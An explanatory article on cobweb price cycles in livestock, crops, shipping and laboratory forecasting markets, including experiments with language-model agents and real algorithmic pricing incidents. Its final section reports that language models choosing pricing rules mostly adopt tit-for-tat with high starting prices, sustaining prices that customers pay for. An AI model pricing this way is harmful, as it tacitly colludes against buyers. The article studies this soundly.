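The swings keep a constant size only if k × T equals π/2, or about 1.57. They fade below that value and grow above it. Larson conceded that economic theory gave little reason for farmers to behave like this, although several people who studied the hog cycle had observed them doing so. Talpaz notes in *Multi-Frequency-Cobweb Model* that Arthur Harlow had also modified the cobweb in 1960 to fit the four-year cycle. The length of the cycle rules out the simplest cobweb for hogs, but forecasting errors can still produce a four-year cycle when farmers respond in other ways.

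### What do farmers seem to expect?

Early studies found that farmers did follow past prices. According to Poitras, Louis Bean found in 1929 that the previous season's price was the main influence on acreage and hog numbers, and that the price two years back often mattered too. Ezekiel found much the same for potatoes. Nerlove assumed that farmers form expectations from past prices, and estimated that the markets for cotton and corn were stable but the market for wheat was unstable. If those estimates are right, forecasting errors could prolong a swing in cotton or corn but could not sustain one by themselves.

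Using last year's price as a forecast can be rational if high prices tend to last for several years. A rational farmer may also change output slowly because changing it is expensive. Gouel (2012), in *Agricultural Price Instability*, cites work by Eckstein showing that such a farmer can produce the same price and output data as a naive or adaptive one. This makes the usual tests hard to interpret, and different studies of the same market have favoured naive, adaptive and rational expectations.

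Some researchers instead estimate a mixture of forecasting methods in the market. Aadland (2002), in *Cattle Cycles, Heterogeneous Expectations and the Age Distribution of Capital*, cites SaangJoon Baak's estimate that about a third of cattle market participants do not use all the available information. Jean-Paul Chavas found that a substantial number of cattle producers behave as if they had naive expectations. For US pork, Chavas estimated that 73% of the market forecasts from past prices. That share could include people who use a good statistical model of past prices as well as people who just expect the last price to continue, so it probably overstates how common naive forecasting is.

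### Could a farmer have profited from the cycle?

Muth expected that anyone who understood a cobweb cycle could profit from it. Hayes and Schmitz tested whether this was true of US hogs between 1902 and 1981. They tried seven simple rules, the first of which was Benner's, alternating two years of expansion with two of contraction. Another rule was to expand after hog prices had fallen for two years in a row and contract after they had risen. They imagined a farmer who doubled the herd when a rule predicted higher prices and sold every pig when it predicted lower ones.

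From 1902 to 1941, all seven rules earned more than keeping a constant herd would have. On average, they captured 45% of the extra profit that perfect foresight would have brought. From 1942 to 1981 the average fell to 29%, and in the second half of that period two of the rules did worse than a constant herd.

No real farm could double or empty its barns that fast, so actual profits would have been smaller. Some predictable price movement would also remain if everyone forecast well, because herds take time to grow. Economists may also have picked rules they already knew had worked. Benner's rule, however, predates the data, and it captured 47% of the perfect-foresight gain over the eighty years. But its success depends on the starting year. If started two years later, it would have produced the opposite decision every year and lost as much as the original gained.

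Hayes and Schmitz argue that farmers could reasonably forgo this profit. National livestock figures were hard to get in the early 1900s, and many farmers kept too few pigs for the extra profit to justify the effort. In Brock and Hommes's model, producers skip costly forecasts for the same reason. Herds later grew, and information became cheaper. From the early 1960s, a futures market in pork bellies also gave farmers a published estimate of future prices, though Hayes and Schmitz found only weak statistical evidence that it helped end the cycle.

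Hayes and Schmitz also estimated how other producers reacted when the first few farmers began to act against the cycle. If the others follow recent prices, they amplify the initial effect, because they expand less after a smaller price rise, which prevents some of the next fall. The estimates show this amplification under all seven rules for 1902 to 1941 but under only two for 1962 to 1981, although the later estimates use just twenty years of data. Hayes and Schmitz conclude that producers who behaved as the cobweb model predicts had become an insignificant share of the industry by the 1960s. In the version published in 1987, they add that outside shocks still occasionally start new cycles, and that several rounds usually pass before enough farmers notice and act against them.

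### Rational ranchers and slow herds

The number of cattle in the United States rises and falls in a cycle of about ten years, and Argentina and Uruguay have similar cycles. When a rancher keeps a heifer (a young cow) for breeding, her first calf takes nearly three years to reach the market. A simple cobweb model with that delay would produce a cycle of about six years.

Rosen, Murphy and Scheinkman (1993), in *Cattle Cycles*, proposed that ranchers forecast correctly and that the biology of the herd produces the cycle. A cow is worth something as beef today, but also as a source of calves. In the version of their model in QuantEcon's *Cattle Cycles*, a tenth of the breeding herd dies each year, and each animal produces 0.85 calves, which join the breeding herd after three years:

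breeding herd = 0.9 × last year's herd + 0.85 × herd three years ago − slaughter.

If ranchers keep ten extra cows this year, they sell ten fewer for beef. Three years later about seven of those cows are still alive and 8.5 of their offspring have grown up, so ranchers have nearly 16 extra animals.

Ranchers decide whether to sell or keep a cow based on how long they expect a market change to last. If demand rises for a single year, they sell more cattle while the price is high, and the herd shrinks. If they expect strong demand to continue, they keep more cows, and slaughter can fall even though beef is expensive. *A Dynamic Model of U. S. Beef Cow Inventories* credits this point to Jarvis (1974).

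When ranchers sell or keep more cows than usual, the herd ends up with too few or too many young animals, and the imbalance returns when those animals grow up. In the model, ranchers adjust the herd until selling a cow now is worth as much as keeping her. Combining that condition with the herd equation produces a fluctuation in the breeding herd that recurs about every 3.4 years and shrinks by a fifth each year. After a one-year shock to demand, the expected price returns smoothly to normal. The herd can therefore cycle even when nobody makes an avoidable forecasting error.

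Aadland objects that a three-to-four-year cycle does not explain a ten-year one. Rosen and colleagues' model appeared to follow the historical data closely, but its inputs were the movements that a statistical model of the same data had left unexplained. A model that spreads the effects of irregular shocks over several years can produce convincing waves even if it has no ten-year cycle of its own.

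Aadland's model gives cows a working life of about ten years. Cows that ranchers keep after a shock all need replacing at the same time, which creates a second peak ten years after the first. If all ranchers foresee this, they spread out the replacements and the later peaks are much smaller. If a third of ranchers are naive, meaning they expect current prices and costs to continue, the later peaks are larger. When about half or more are naive, the model no longer settles. In this model, the lifespan of a cow sets the length of each cycle, and forecasting errors make the cycles continue for longer.

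Ordinary random shocks blur these echoes because each new shock arrives before the echoes of the last one have faded. Aadland therefore simulated four large shocks, dated 1933, 1943, 1974 and 1981, to represent the Depression, the Second World War, and the two oil crises with the recessions that followed. All four events affected the beef trade, but Aadland chose them already knowing the history of the cattle cycle, so a good match would only modestly support the model.

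### Harvests and storage

Weather affects annual crops directly, and grain, unlike live pigs, can be stored. Traders store grain if they expect next year's price to cover today's price plus interest, spoilage and warehouse costs. In Gouel's illustration, interest is 3%, spoilage is 1%, and storage costs 2% of the normal price. Traders who expect a price of 100 next year will therefore buy grain at any price below about 94.

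Traders who store grain support the price by buying after a good harvest, but a very large harvest can still lower it because the stored grain will also reduce next year's price. In a bad year, traders sell their stocks, which holds down the price until the stocks run out. After that, only consumers can adjust, by buying less, and the price may jump. Storage therefore produces long calm periods broken by spikes, with more very high prices than very low ones.

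Gouel compares this explanation with the cobweb by looking at the correlation between prices in successive years. Under naive expectations the correlation is negative, for example −0.8 when g is 0.8. It is zero if farmers have rational expectations, nobody stores grain, and shocks are unrelated from year to year. Storage makes it positive because grain stored after a good harvest keeps prices low for several years.

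| Explanation | Correlation between successive years' prices | Effect of wider trade on price swings |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting errors alone (basic cobweb) | Negative | None |
| Harvest shocks, rational farmers, no storage | Zero | Smaller swings |
| Harvest shocks, rational farmers, storage | Positive | Smaller swings |
| Historical record | Strongly positive | Smaller swings |

Angus Deaton and Guy Laroque established the positive correlation using annual prices for 13 commodities, including copper and tin, from 1900 to 1987. They did not consider this a clear success for the storage model, because their version produced too little correlation. Later researchers traced part of the shortfall to imprecise calculations and to the way Deaton and Laroque represented storage costs. Storage models with different costs have since fitted the data much better.

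If harvests cause price swings, wider trade should steady prices, because a bad harvest in one region can coincide with a good one elsewhere. If forecasting errors were the only cause, joining identical markets would not steady prices, since farmers in all of them would make the same errors. Historical studies show that price swings shrank as trade became cheaper and grew when wars or government policies isolated markets. Gouel takes this as clear evidence against forecasting errors as the sole cause and tentatively favours models with rational expectations and storage.

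Forecasting errors could still make harvest shocks worse. Gouel describes a model by Rod Tyers and Kym Anderson in which farmers have adaptive expectations and harvests vary at random, and wider trade still steadies prices. Gouel's survey also leaves out livestock, for which the correlation test is less useful. In a smooth four-year cycle, prices have almost no correlation one year apart and a strongly negative correlation two years apart, so a hog cycle caused entirely by forecasting errors might show no negative correlation from one year to the next.

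### Ships

Shipping has similar booms, although it has no harvests or breeding herds. In 2015, Robin Greenwood and Samuel Hanson studied dry bulk carriers, which transport cargoes such as coal and grain. When these ships earned a lot, owners paid high prices for used ships and ordered many new ones, but later earned low returns.

Greenwood and Hanson explained this with two forecasting errors. Shipowners expected strong demand to last longer than it did, and they underestimated how many ships their competitors would order. The pig farmer makes the second error too. Changes in demand set off the booms, but Greenwood and Hanson estimated that modest forecasting errors were enough to cause large extra swings in ship prices and investment.

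### How large is the share?

The share of price swings that comes from forecasting error depends on g and on how many producers forecast badly. Suppose unrelated shocks hit a basic cobweb every period, and that a share n of producers have rational expectations while the rest are naive. Ignoring its sign, Brock and Hommes's multiplier for such a market is

m = g(1 − n)/(1 + g × n).

It would be zero if everyone had rational expectations, so the fraction of the price variance due to naive forecasting is m².

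| Share of producers who are naive | g = 0.8 | g = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 3% | 6% |
| 73% | 23% | 61% |
| All | 64% | Swings grow without limit |

The first two rows use Baak's figure for cattle and Chavas's for pork, and treat everyone in those groups as naive. In real markets, herds carry shocks forward even when ranchers forecast well, and producers who are not naive make forecasting errors too. But a small minority of naive producers has little effect here because the others offset much of their error.

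For annual crops, the strong positive correlation between successive prices suggests that forecasting errors cause a share of price variance near the bottom of this range. For US hogs before 1941, when simple rules captured almost half the gains from perfect foresight, these errors could plausibly have caused about half of the variance. Hayes and Schmitz's results suggest a much smaller share by the 1960s.

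## How do people and language models forecast in laboratory markets?

Farm records show prices and herd sizes but not what farmers expected, so economists must infer how much of a swing came from bad forecasts. In a laboratory, they can choose the supply and demand curves, ask each participant for a forecast, and calculate the price from the answers. The price then changes only in response to the forecasts and the random shocks the experimenters add.

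### Three cobwebs with human forecasters

Hommes and colleagues tested their three markets with S-shaped supply, where g was 0.87, 1.96 and 7.75, with 108 people, mostly undergraduates. Each market had six groups of six people, and each group forecast the price for 50 periods. Participants knew that they were advising producers and that supply and demand determined the price. They did not know the curves, the size of their group, or that their own forecasts affected the price. They saw only past prices and their own past forecasts.

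A computer turned each forecast into an amount of output and found the price at which buyers would take the total:

price = (13.8 − total output of the six producers)/1.5 + shock.

Each producer made between 0 and 2 units. The shocks had a variance of 0.25, and the price would have had the same variance if everyone had formed rational expectations. A perfect forecast earned 1,300 points. Participants lost 260 points multiplied by the squared error of their forecast, and earned nothing if they were off by more than about 2.2.

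All 18 groups got the average price right to within 0.22, but they differed in how much the price moved around that average. The table shows the range across the six groups in each market, and the variance that naive forecasting would eventually have produced.

| g | Price variance, all 50 periods | Price variance, last 25 periods | Variance if everyone were naive | Earnings as a share of rational earnings |
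|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.87 | 0.31–0.41 | 0.29–0.32 | About 1 | 90% |
| 1.96 | 0.46–0.80 | 0.26–0.60 | About 15 | 81% |
| 7.75 | 1.56–4.23 | 0.66–3.32 | About 16 | 49% |

Naive expectations do not describe any of these markets well. Even with g at 0.87, people kept the price much steadier than the naive rule would have. In the other two markets, no group showed the wide two-cycle that naive forecasting produces.

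Adaptive expectations come closer to the observed size of the price swings but get their pattern wrong. With g at 7.75 and an updating weight of 0.2, the price variance would be about 1.6, similar to that of the calmest groups. But the price would alternate between high and low so regularly that successive prices would have a correlation of nearly −0.9. Hommes and colleagues found almost no correlation between successive prices in their groups, and the price alternated with any regularity in only one of the six groups in this market.

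Rational expectations fit the first market well after people had 25 periods to learn. In the last 25 periods, the variance was still significantly higher than rational expectations predict in five of the six groups with g at 1.96 and in all six with g at 7.75. Hommes and colleagues point out that rational expectations fit only where naive expectations would also have settled. But they tested one value of g below 1 and two above it, so rational expectations could stop fitting anywhere between 0.87 and 1.96. Swings in the middle market were also still shrinking when the experiment ended.

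The idea that people learn from the average of all past prices explains their forecasts no better. In a simulation of the third market, this rule brought the price close to equilibrium within about ten periods, but only one human group in that market seemed to be approaching equilibrium after 50 periods.

### Could the participants have done better?

Hommes and colleagues concluded that the prices had no structure that a clever participant could easily have exploited. They tested for correlations over time, but with 50 prices the test would usually miss a correlation weaker than about 0.28. More importantly, when past prices don't help predict the next one, the best forecast is the average price, and the participants were not using it.

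The study's figures show that participants in the third market could not predict the swings and could have earned more by not trying to. Someone who averaged the first 25 prices and forecast that number for the remaining 25 periods would have earned at least 20,100 points on average across the six groups, given the same prices, whereas participants earned about 17,600. If all six members of a group had done this, most of the swings would also have disappeared.

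Hommes and colleagues attribute the extra price movement to the diversity of participants' beliefs, but diversity can explain only part of it. Each producer's output lies between 0 and 2, so its variance is at most 1, and the total output of six producers with independent forecasts has a variance of at most 6. Dividing by 1.5² and adding the variance of the shocks gives a price variance of at most about 2.9. Two of the groups in the third market had price variances above 4, so their members' forecasts probably rose and fell together. Participants couldn't see each other's forecasts, but they all saw the same prices.

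### The same slope with the opposite sign

The cobweb experiment cannot show whether people would behave differently under positive feedback. Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues (2004), in *Forming Price Expectations in Positive and Negative Feedback Systems*, an early account of the experiment they published in 2009, compared two markets that differed only in the direction of the feedback. They divided 78 people into 13 groups of six. In six groups the price followed

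price = (20/21) × (123 − average forecast) + shock,

and in the other seven it followed

price = (20/21) × (average forecast + 3) + shock.

Both markets have an equilibrium price of 60. A one-unit rise in the average forecast raises the price by 20/21, or about 0.95, in one market and lowers it by the same amount in the other. This time the experimenters told participants in words how forecasts affected the price.

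If a group's average forecast is 70, the price under negative feedback is about 50.5, so the forecast is almost 20 too high. Under positive feedback the price is about 69.5, so the forecast is only about 0.5 too high. Participants earned nothing when they missed by 7 or more. If everyone in a group forecast 70, they would therefore earn nothing under negative feedback and over 99% of the maximum under positive feedback, even though 70 is equally far from equilibrium in both markets.

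Under negative feedback, many participants began by repeating the last price, earned nothing, and quickly tried something else. The large price swings were mostly over before the tenth period, and the price then stayed near 60. Under positive feedback, participants made similar forecasts almost from the start, but the price drifted above and below 60 in slow waves, and in some groups it had not settled after 50 periods. A single careless forecast could set off a new wave under positive feedback, though it did little harm under negative feedback.

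Naive forecasters would have settled in both markets, but slowly, taking about 14 periods to halve the distance to equilibrium. People settled faster than this under negative feedback, but under positive feedback they tended to extend the latest price change and so overshot the equilibrium, which naive forecasters would have approached steadily.

Heemeijer and colleagues also split the forecasting errors into a part shared by all six members of a group and a part that differed between them. If errors were independent, the shared part would be about a sixth of the total. It averaged over 60% in both markets and was larger under negative feedback. They took this as a sign that people form expectations in much the same way. But random price shocks also count as shared error, because they affect every forecaster equally. The errors of six perfect forecasters would be 100% shared. Under negative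 feedback, where prices soon stayed close to equilibrium, much of the shared error may come from these shocks.

### Six copies of GPT

In *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, Del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025) reran both markets with language models in place of people. Each market had six agents, all using GPT-3.5 or all using GPT-4, in versions that OpenAI released in late 2023. The agents received nearly the same instructions as the human participants. In each period, every agent wrote a few sentences of reasoning and then gave a forecast.

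Under negative feedback, people typically settled within 10 periods, GPT-4 took 10 to 15, and GPT-3.5 took about 25. The swings among GPT-3.5 agents sometimes grew before fading. Under positive feedback, both models followed trends, as people do.

These times depended on how many of its own earlier replies each agent could see. Every agent saw all past prices and its own past forecasts, but del Rio-Chanona and colleagues varied whether it also saw its last one, three or five replies, including the reasoning. GPT-4 settled when it saw three or five replies, but when it saw only one it did not settle and its forecasts stayed far from the price. Agents that repeated the last price would have done better, ending within 2 of equilibrium after starting 20 away. A developer who might show agents fewer replies just to save money could therefore prevent a market from settling.

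The agents also differed less from one another than people did. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimated how much weight each forecaster put on the last price, the previous forecast, the equilibrium price and the latest price change. The estimates varied widely among people and less among copies of the same model.

It is less clear which rule the copies followed. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe all the agents under negative feedback as naive at one point, but elsewhere they call the models less naive than people and more attached to their own previous forecasts. They estimated the rules mostly from periods after the price had settled, when the last price, the previous forecast and the equilibrium price were all close to 60, so it is hard to tell which of them a forecaster was using. The speed of settling is also evidence about the rule. Naive agents that started 10 away from equilibrium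 would need about 25 periods to come within 3 of it. GPT-3.5 took about that long, while GPT-4 was faster and so probably used something better than the naive rule.

With g at 20/21, adaptive forecasters settle at any updating weight up to 1, whether they update very cautiously or simply forecast the last price. Trend-followers who start from the last price make the swings grow if they add even 3% of the latest change. The results therefore suggest that the models did not extend trends under negative feedback, but they do not show whether the same agents would settle in a less stable market, with g at 2 or 8.

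### Newer models

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are several generations old, but as of December 2026 nobody seems to have published a rerun of the negative-feedback market with newer models, with different models in the same market, or with g above 1. *Machine Spirits* (2026) puts language models in a forecasting market, but with positive feedback. The closest evidence comes from experiments that share some features of a cobweb market.

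Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Machines Meet Each Other*, asked 50 GPT-5 agents to forecast one another's choices. Each agent could pay a price to join a group. Joining was worth a different amount to each agent, from 0 to 49, plus a bonus for every other agent that joined. With a bonus of b and a shared forecast of turnout, the number that join is roughly

turnout = 50 − price + b × expected turnout.

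This is positive feedback, but at both bonuses tested, 0.25 and 0.75, it is weak enough that only one forecast comes true at each price.

GPT-5's forecasts were too low when the price was low and too high when it was high. Without any history, the typical error was 6.7 agents with the small bonus and 14.0 with the large one. The large bonus makes the task harder because a price rise of 1 lowers the correct forecast by 4 agents, compared with about 1.3 under the small bonus.

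These errors may be due to missing information rather than bad reasoning by GPT-5. To calculate the correct turnout, an agent must know how much joining is worth to the others. Liu and colleagues list the payoff rule, the price and the previous turnout among the information the agents received, but not the range of the other agents' values. Without that range, a guess near the middle would be sensible.

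Past results helped most when prices moved steadily in one direction. With falling prices and the large bonus, a longer history cut the typical error from 17.2 to 5.0. When prices zigzagged towards a middle value, the error fell only from 18.7 to 13.9. Liu and colleagues chose these prices in advance, whereas in a cobweb market the forecasters cause the zigzag.

### Crowding onto the same side

The best recent evidence on negative feedback comes from the minority game, which has no prices. An odd number of players each choose side A or side B, and those on the less crowded side win. If most players forecast that A will be less crowded and choose it, the forecast is wrong. In *Crowded at the Frontier*, Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026) had 11 agents play the game, each seeing the last three winning sides. They varied how many agents used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and how many used the smaller Flash-Lite.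 Agents gained 1 point for a win and lost 1 for a loss. Volatility here measures how unevenly the agents split, and would be 1 if they all tossed coins.

| Pro agents out of 11 | Average payoff, Pro | Average payoff, Flash-Lite | Volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | −0.26 | 1.00 |
| 1 | −0.13 | −0.25 | 0.89 |
| 3 | −0.27 | −0.24 | 0.97 |
| 6 | −0.46 | −0.13 | 1.60 |
| 11 | −0.40 | – | 2.59 |

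Flash-Lite did about as well as coin tossing, which would lose 0.25 per round because most players are always on the losing side. A single Pro agent did somewhat better than the ten Flash-Lite agents around it, but the difference could have been due to chance. Six Pro agents did much worse than the five Flash-Lite agents because the Pro agents tended to make the same choice, which put them in the losing majority.

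The formula for correlated errors explains the last row. The choices of the 11 Pro agents had an average correlation of only 0.16, but each agent is correlated with ten others, so the volatility is 1 + 10 × 0.16 = 2.6. The 11 agents spread out no better than about four independent agents would.

The agents' losses may not have come from overthinking what the others would do. Chong and colleagues calculate that six agents sharing any fairly consistent rule would lose by nearly as much, even if the rule ignored the other players. They also gave every agent a private random number that it could use to vary its choice. With six Pro agents, volatility fell from 1.60 to 1.06, but Pro still earned less than Flash-Lite. The study is a small pilot, with one to three runs of each mixture and 50 counted rounds per run.

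Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, found a similar disadvantage for larger models in groups of three or four agents. Each agent decided whether to request a unit of a limited resource, and too many requests overloaded the system. Groups of larger models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, overloaded it 72.5% of the time, compared with 53.8% for smaller models. Other settings also differed between the runs, so the gap may not be due to model size alone.

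Mori and Johnson stress that random choice would have done far better. With three agents and room for one, the system overloads in only 26% of rounds if each agent requests a unit with probability one third. But the agents were told to maximise their own points, and they also earned a point by staying out of an overloaded system. Three players randomising to maximise their own points would each request a unit half the time and overload the system in half the rounds. The smaller models' overload rate is close to that, so only the larger models' extra overloads look like poor play in the game they were given.

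In *MANGO Arena* (2026), agents manage the stages of a supply chain and decide how much to order from the stage above them. All three models tested turned modest changes in customer demand into larger swings in orders, and the swings grew at each stage further from the customer. One retailer's orders ran 0, 18, 18, 18, 12, 0, 0, 24, 24, 0, 12, 0. The retailer let its stock run down and then reordered in bulk, although placing an order carried no fixed cost. The swings grew even though the agents shared their orders, stock levels or forecasts in most of their messages to one another.

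## What do algorithmic pricing incidents show?

The people and language models in the laboratory markets forecast prices because the experimenters asked them to, but much of the pricing software that companies use makes no forecast. It applies a fixed rule to current data, such as a rival's price. When several programs respond to one another, their rules form a loop that can push prices further and further in one direction, repeat a cycle, or turn one large sale into a cascade of selling. Some incidents involve no loop, only faulty software. Several of the best-known incidents are relevant to what could go wrong with a shared forecast, though none works quite like the pig farmer's cycle.

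### A $23.7 million book

In the spring of 2011, a researcher in the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory looked on Amazon for *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Used copies started at $35.54, but the two new ones cost more than $1.7 million each. Eisen, in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, explains how he worked out the cause by watching the listings from day to day. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Each full round therefore multiplied both prices by

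0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268.

A price that grows by 27% a day doubles about every three days. At that rate, a price of $135 would take about 51 days to reach $23,698,655.93, the actual peak on 18 April.

Either rule would have been harmless against a rival with a fixed price. Profnath presumably wanted to be the cheapest seller by a small margin. Eisen's best guess is that bordeebook did not own the book and charged enough to cover buying profnath's copy if a customer ordered it.

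The prices ran away upwards without oscillating, and no forecast was involved. The two booksellers' combined multiplier was positive, unlike the multiplier in a naive cobweb, so prices kept moving in the same direction. Because it was also above 1, they rose. Neither rule seems to have taken account of sales or of the used copies at $35.54, so the price could not fall even if nobody bought the book. If bordeebook had added less than 0.17% to profnath's price, the combined multiplier would have been below 1, and both prices would have fallen towards zero.

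On 19 April, profnath's price dropped to $106.23, probably because someone had looked at it. Bordeebook's price soon dropped to $134.97, again about 1.2706 times profnath's. Bordeebook was evidently still using its rule, so prices would have started growing again if profnath had gone back to its old one.

### Goods for a penny

Between 7pm and 8pm on 12 December 2014, goods from many independent sellers on Amazon's British site went on sale for as little as a penny. The sellers all used RepricerExpress, a program that adjusts prices to keep them competitive. Channel 4 News' *Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch* (2014) reports that one video games retailer had already shipped goods worth £10,990.78, for which customers had paid £146.59.

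Fortune's *Businesses livid as software glitch causes their stock to sell* (2014) blamed a "self-reinforcing loop". This is possible, because programs that undercut one another can drive prices down much as the booksellers' programs drove them up. But the software company's own statements do not mention a loop. Its chief executive said that a problem "caused incorrect pricing to be sent to Amazon" (ChannelX, 2014). To repair the damage, the company restored the prices sellers had originally entered.

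A price war should also have stopped at the minimum price each seller had set. Practical Ecommerce's *The end of automated Amazon repricing* points out that the software did not apply those minimums. A loop could have reached a penny only if that safeguard had also failed, so a single software fault is the simpler explanation. The company was still looking for the cause two days later, so plain error is the most likely classification, but it is not certain.

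The incident still shows a risk of shared software. If each seller had written its own program, a fault would probably have hurt only one shop. Because they all relied on one supplier, the same fault hit them in the same hour, which is the extreme case of correlated errors. Amazon could cancel most of the orders, but farmers who acted on a faulty price forecast would not find out until their pigs were ready for market, too late to change how many they raised.

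### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and then recovered most of their losses within minutes. A joint report by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published that September, centres on the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index. An asset manager wanted to sell 75,000 of these contracts to protect part of a $75 billion portfolio. The manager set its program to target sales of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

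The rule looks cautious because heavy trading usually means there are plenty of buyers, but that afternoon few investors wanted to buy contracts and keep them. High-frequency traders, whose programs hold a position only briefly, bought from the sell program and quickly sold again, often to one another. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. The sell program counted all this trading as volume and sold faster.

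As a rough calculation, suppose each contract such a program sells leads to m contracts of trading within a minute, counting the original sale and every resale. For each contract sold in one minute, the program then sells 0.09 × m in the next, so its selling accelerates if m is above about 11. In a calm market, a contract soon reaches somebody who wants to keep it, so m stays small.

Meanwhile the falling price led some traders to sell and others to withdraw, which made the price fall further in a positive feedback loop. The E-mini lost more than 5% in under five minutes. Then the exchange's systems automatically paused trading in it for five seconds, buyers returned, and the price began to recover.

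CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, disputed how much the sell program mattered, noting that its 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the 5.7 million traded that day and less than 9% of those traded while it was running. The first figure is weak evidence because the program did all its selling in about 20 minutes. The second is what the program's rule would produce. The regulators' report contains better evidence for CME Group's position. It found that the program kept selling for several minutes while the price was rising again, so the program's selling was not enough to cause a crash without the shortage of buyers.

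*The Flash Crash*, a study that uses the exchange's records of individual trades, concludes that the fast traders, whom many people blamed for the crash, did not cause it and traded on 6 May much as they had on the three days before. But passing contracts on quickly can be harmless when buyers are plentiful and, when buyers are scarce, still inflate the volume that a sell program relies on. Testing each program separately in a normal market would probably not have revealed this danger.

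### Zillow's house prices

Zillow, an American property website, bought homes to renovate and resell. It relied on a forecast because it had to commit to a purchase before it knew the resale price. In the third quarter of 2021, it bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032, as Michigan Public (2021) reported. In November, Zillow Group (2021) announced that it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its staff. It had written down the value of its homes by about $304 million, because it had bought them for more than it now expected to get. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the next quarter, mainly on homes that it had not finished buying. When its forecast changed, Zillow could not cancel everything it had started.

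Zillow Group's chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices". On its 2021 earnings call, the company said its forecasts had missed "in both directions". Its return per home had swung from a gain of 5.76% to an expected loss of 5% to 7%. Zillow also could not renovate and resell homes as fast as it had planned, which made forecasting harder because it had to predict prices further ahead.

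A large buyer whose forecast is too high can push prices up and make the forecast look right for a while. Zillow's purchases may have done this in some neighbourhoods, but they were far too small to move a national market in which more than a million homes are sold each quarter. The losses are therefore best explained as one forecaster's error and are not evidence of a cycle, even though the forecasts were wrong first in one direction and then in the other.

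If most home buyers had used Zillow's model, its error would have caused losses well beyond Zillow. They would have bid too much at once, and the rising prices would have seemed to confirm the forecast. Companies holding homes for resale would later have tried to sell them at the same time. Zillow's rivals and ordinary buyers valued homes in other ways, which limited the damage.

### Price wars that start again

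Some pricing programs produce lasting cycles. In an Edgeworth cycle, rival sellers undercut each other in small steps until the price war becomes too costly. One then raises its price sharply, the other follows to just below it, and the undercutting begins again. *Detecting Edgeworth Cycles* (2021) notes that the economist Francis Edgeworth described something closer to "perpetual motion" than to a regular cycle. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole worked out the modern theory in 1988.

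Suppose two sellers take turns setting a whole-number price between 2 and 10. They have no costs, and one customer per period buys from the cheaper seller. Each seller goes 1 below the rival's price, or back to 10 if that is impossible. Starting from 10, the lower price falls by 1 each turn until it reaches 2. The next seller cannot go lower and returns to 10, so the rival makes one more sale at 2. The rival then moves to 9 and the cycle repeats.

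Over two full cycles, each seller earns about 2.6 per period. If both had stayed at 2 and split the sales, each would have earned 1. A seller that returns to 10 loses the next sale but starts a profitable new round. Each would rather the other went first, so in Maskin and Tirole's theory the timing of the return is random.

The cycle would continue even if both sellers in the example predicted every price exactly. This is the main difference from a cobweb model, where a correct forecast removes the swing at once.

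| | Cobweb | Edgeworth cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers | Many, each too small to move the price | A few, who watch one another |
| What they choose | Output, before they know the price | Price, in reply to a rival |
| Basic pattern | Above equilibrium, then below it | Many small cuts, then one large rise |
| What sets the length | The production delay | The size of the cuts and the speed of replies |
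| Effect of perfect forecasts | The cycle ends | The cycle can continue |

Petrol stations provide much of the evidence. *Detecting Edgeworth Cycles* compares methods for finding such cycles in station prices from Western Australia, New South Wales and Germany. Most methods worked well on the Australian data, but only a few detected the subtler German cycles. Whether stations with cycles seemed to have higher or lower profit margins also depended on the method. A jagged price pattern does not prove that rivals are undercutting each other, because a monopolist could produce a similar one by varying its price over time to charge different customers different amounts.

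On Amazon, the cycles come from software that sellers choose. *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* finds that sellers who adopted repricing tools cut their prices by about 17%, and market prices fell by nearly 10%. The companies that make these tools then developed "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise a seller's price in the hope that competitors will follow. In markets with fewer than six serious competitors, adopting such a strategy eventually raised market prices by 11.4%. Maskin and Tirole's model fits these data less well than one in which sellers choose from the rules their software offers. In that second model, the price averaged over a cycle equals what a monopolist would charge. Cycles were still relatively rare, even among products with at least one seller who used a repricing tool.

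The ready-made rules that a software company offers can affect how common cycling rules become. In *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*, Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026) asked 966 people to build pricing rules on a dashboard like those that Amazon sellers use. Pairs of rules then competed for 50 periods in a market like the one in the example, with prices from 2 to 10. People rarely invented a cycling rule, but when the dashboard offered three ready-made rules, including a cycling rule, about 30% of the submitted rules were cycling rules, and prices became more volatile.

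### Language models that settle on high prices

Sellers can also leave the choice of rule to an AI. Hillenbrand and colleagues list several repricing companies that already sell fully autonomous modes, and Amazon's assistant can change prices if the seller approves. The researchers gave the dashboard to Llama 3.3, Qwen 3.5 and GLM-5 to see what rules the models would choose, and tested Qwen 3.5 and GLM-5 with and without extended reasoning.

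Llama's prices were lower than those of people who had received no advice, whose market price averaged 3.43. GLM-5 with reasoning reached the highest prices of any group, human or AI. When Hillenbrand and colleagues paired only models with reasoning, including pairs of different models, the average price was 5.20, close to the average for people whose dashboard recommended a high-price rule and let them adopt it with one click.

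Most of the models, especially those with reasoning, chose some form of tit-for-tat with a high starting price. A tit-for-tat seller matches the rival's last price. If both start at 10 and neither cuts, the price stays at 10. A seller who cuts to 9 wins the next sale, but the rival then matches the lower price, which ends the advantage and leaves both at 9. When two such programs start at 10, they avoid both the price war and the cycle, and their customers pay five times the lowest possible price.

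The effect may depend partly on both sellers getting the same advice. Among people, the one-click recommendation raised the average price by 1.85. When Hillenbrand and colleagues ran first-round rules from people with the recommendation against rules from people without it, the increase was only 0.63. That comparison leaves out what people learned in later rounds, but it suggests that a supplier's advice can raise prices more when both sellers get it than when only one does.

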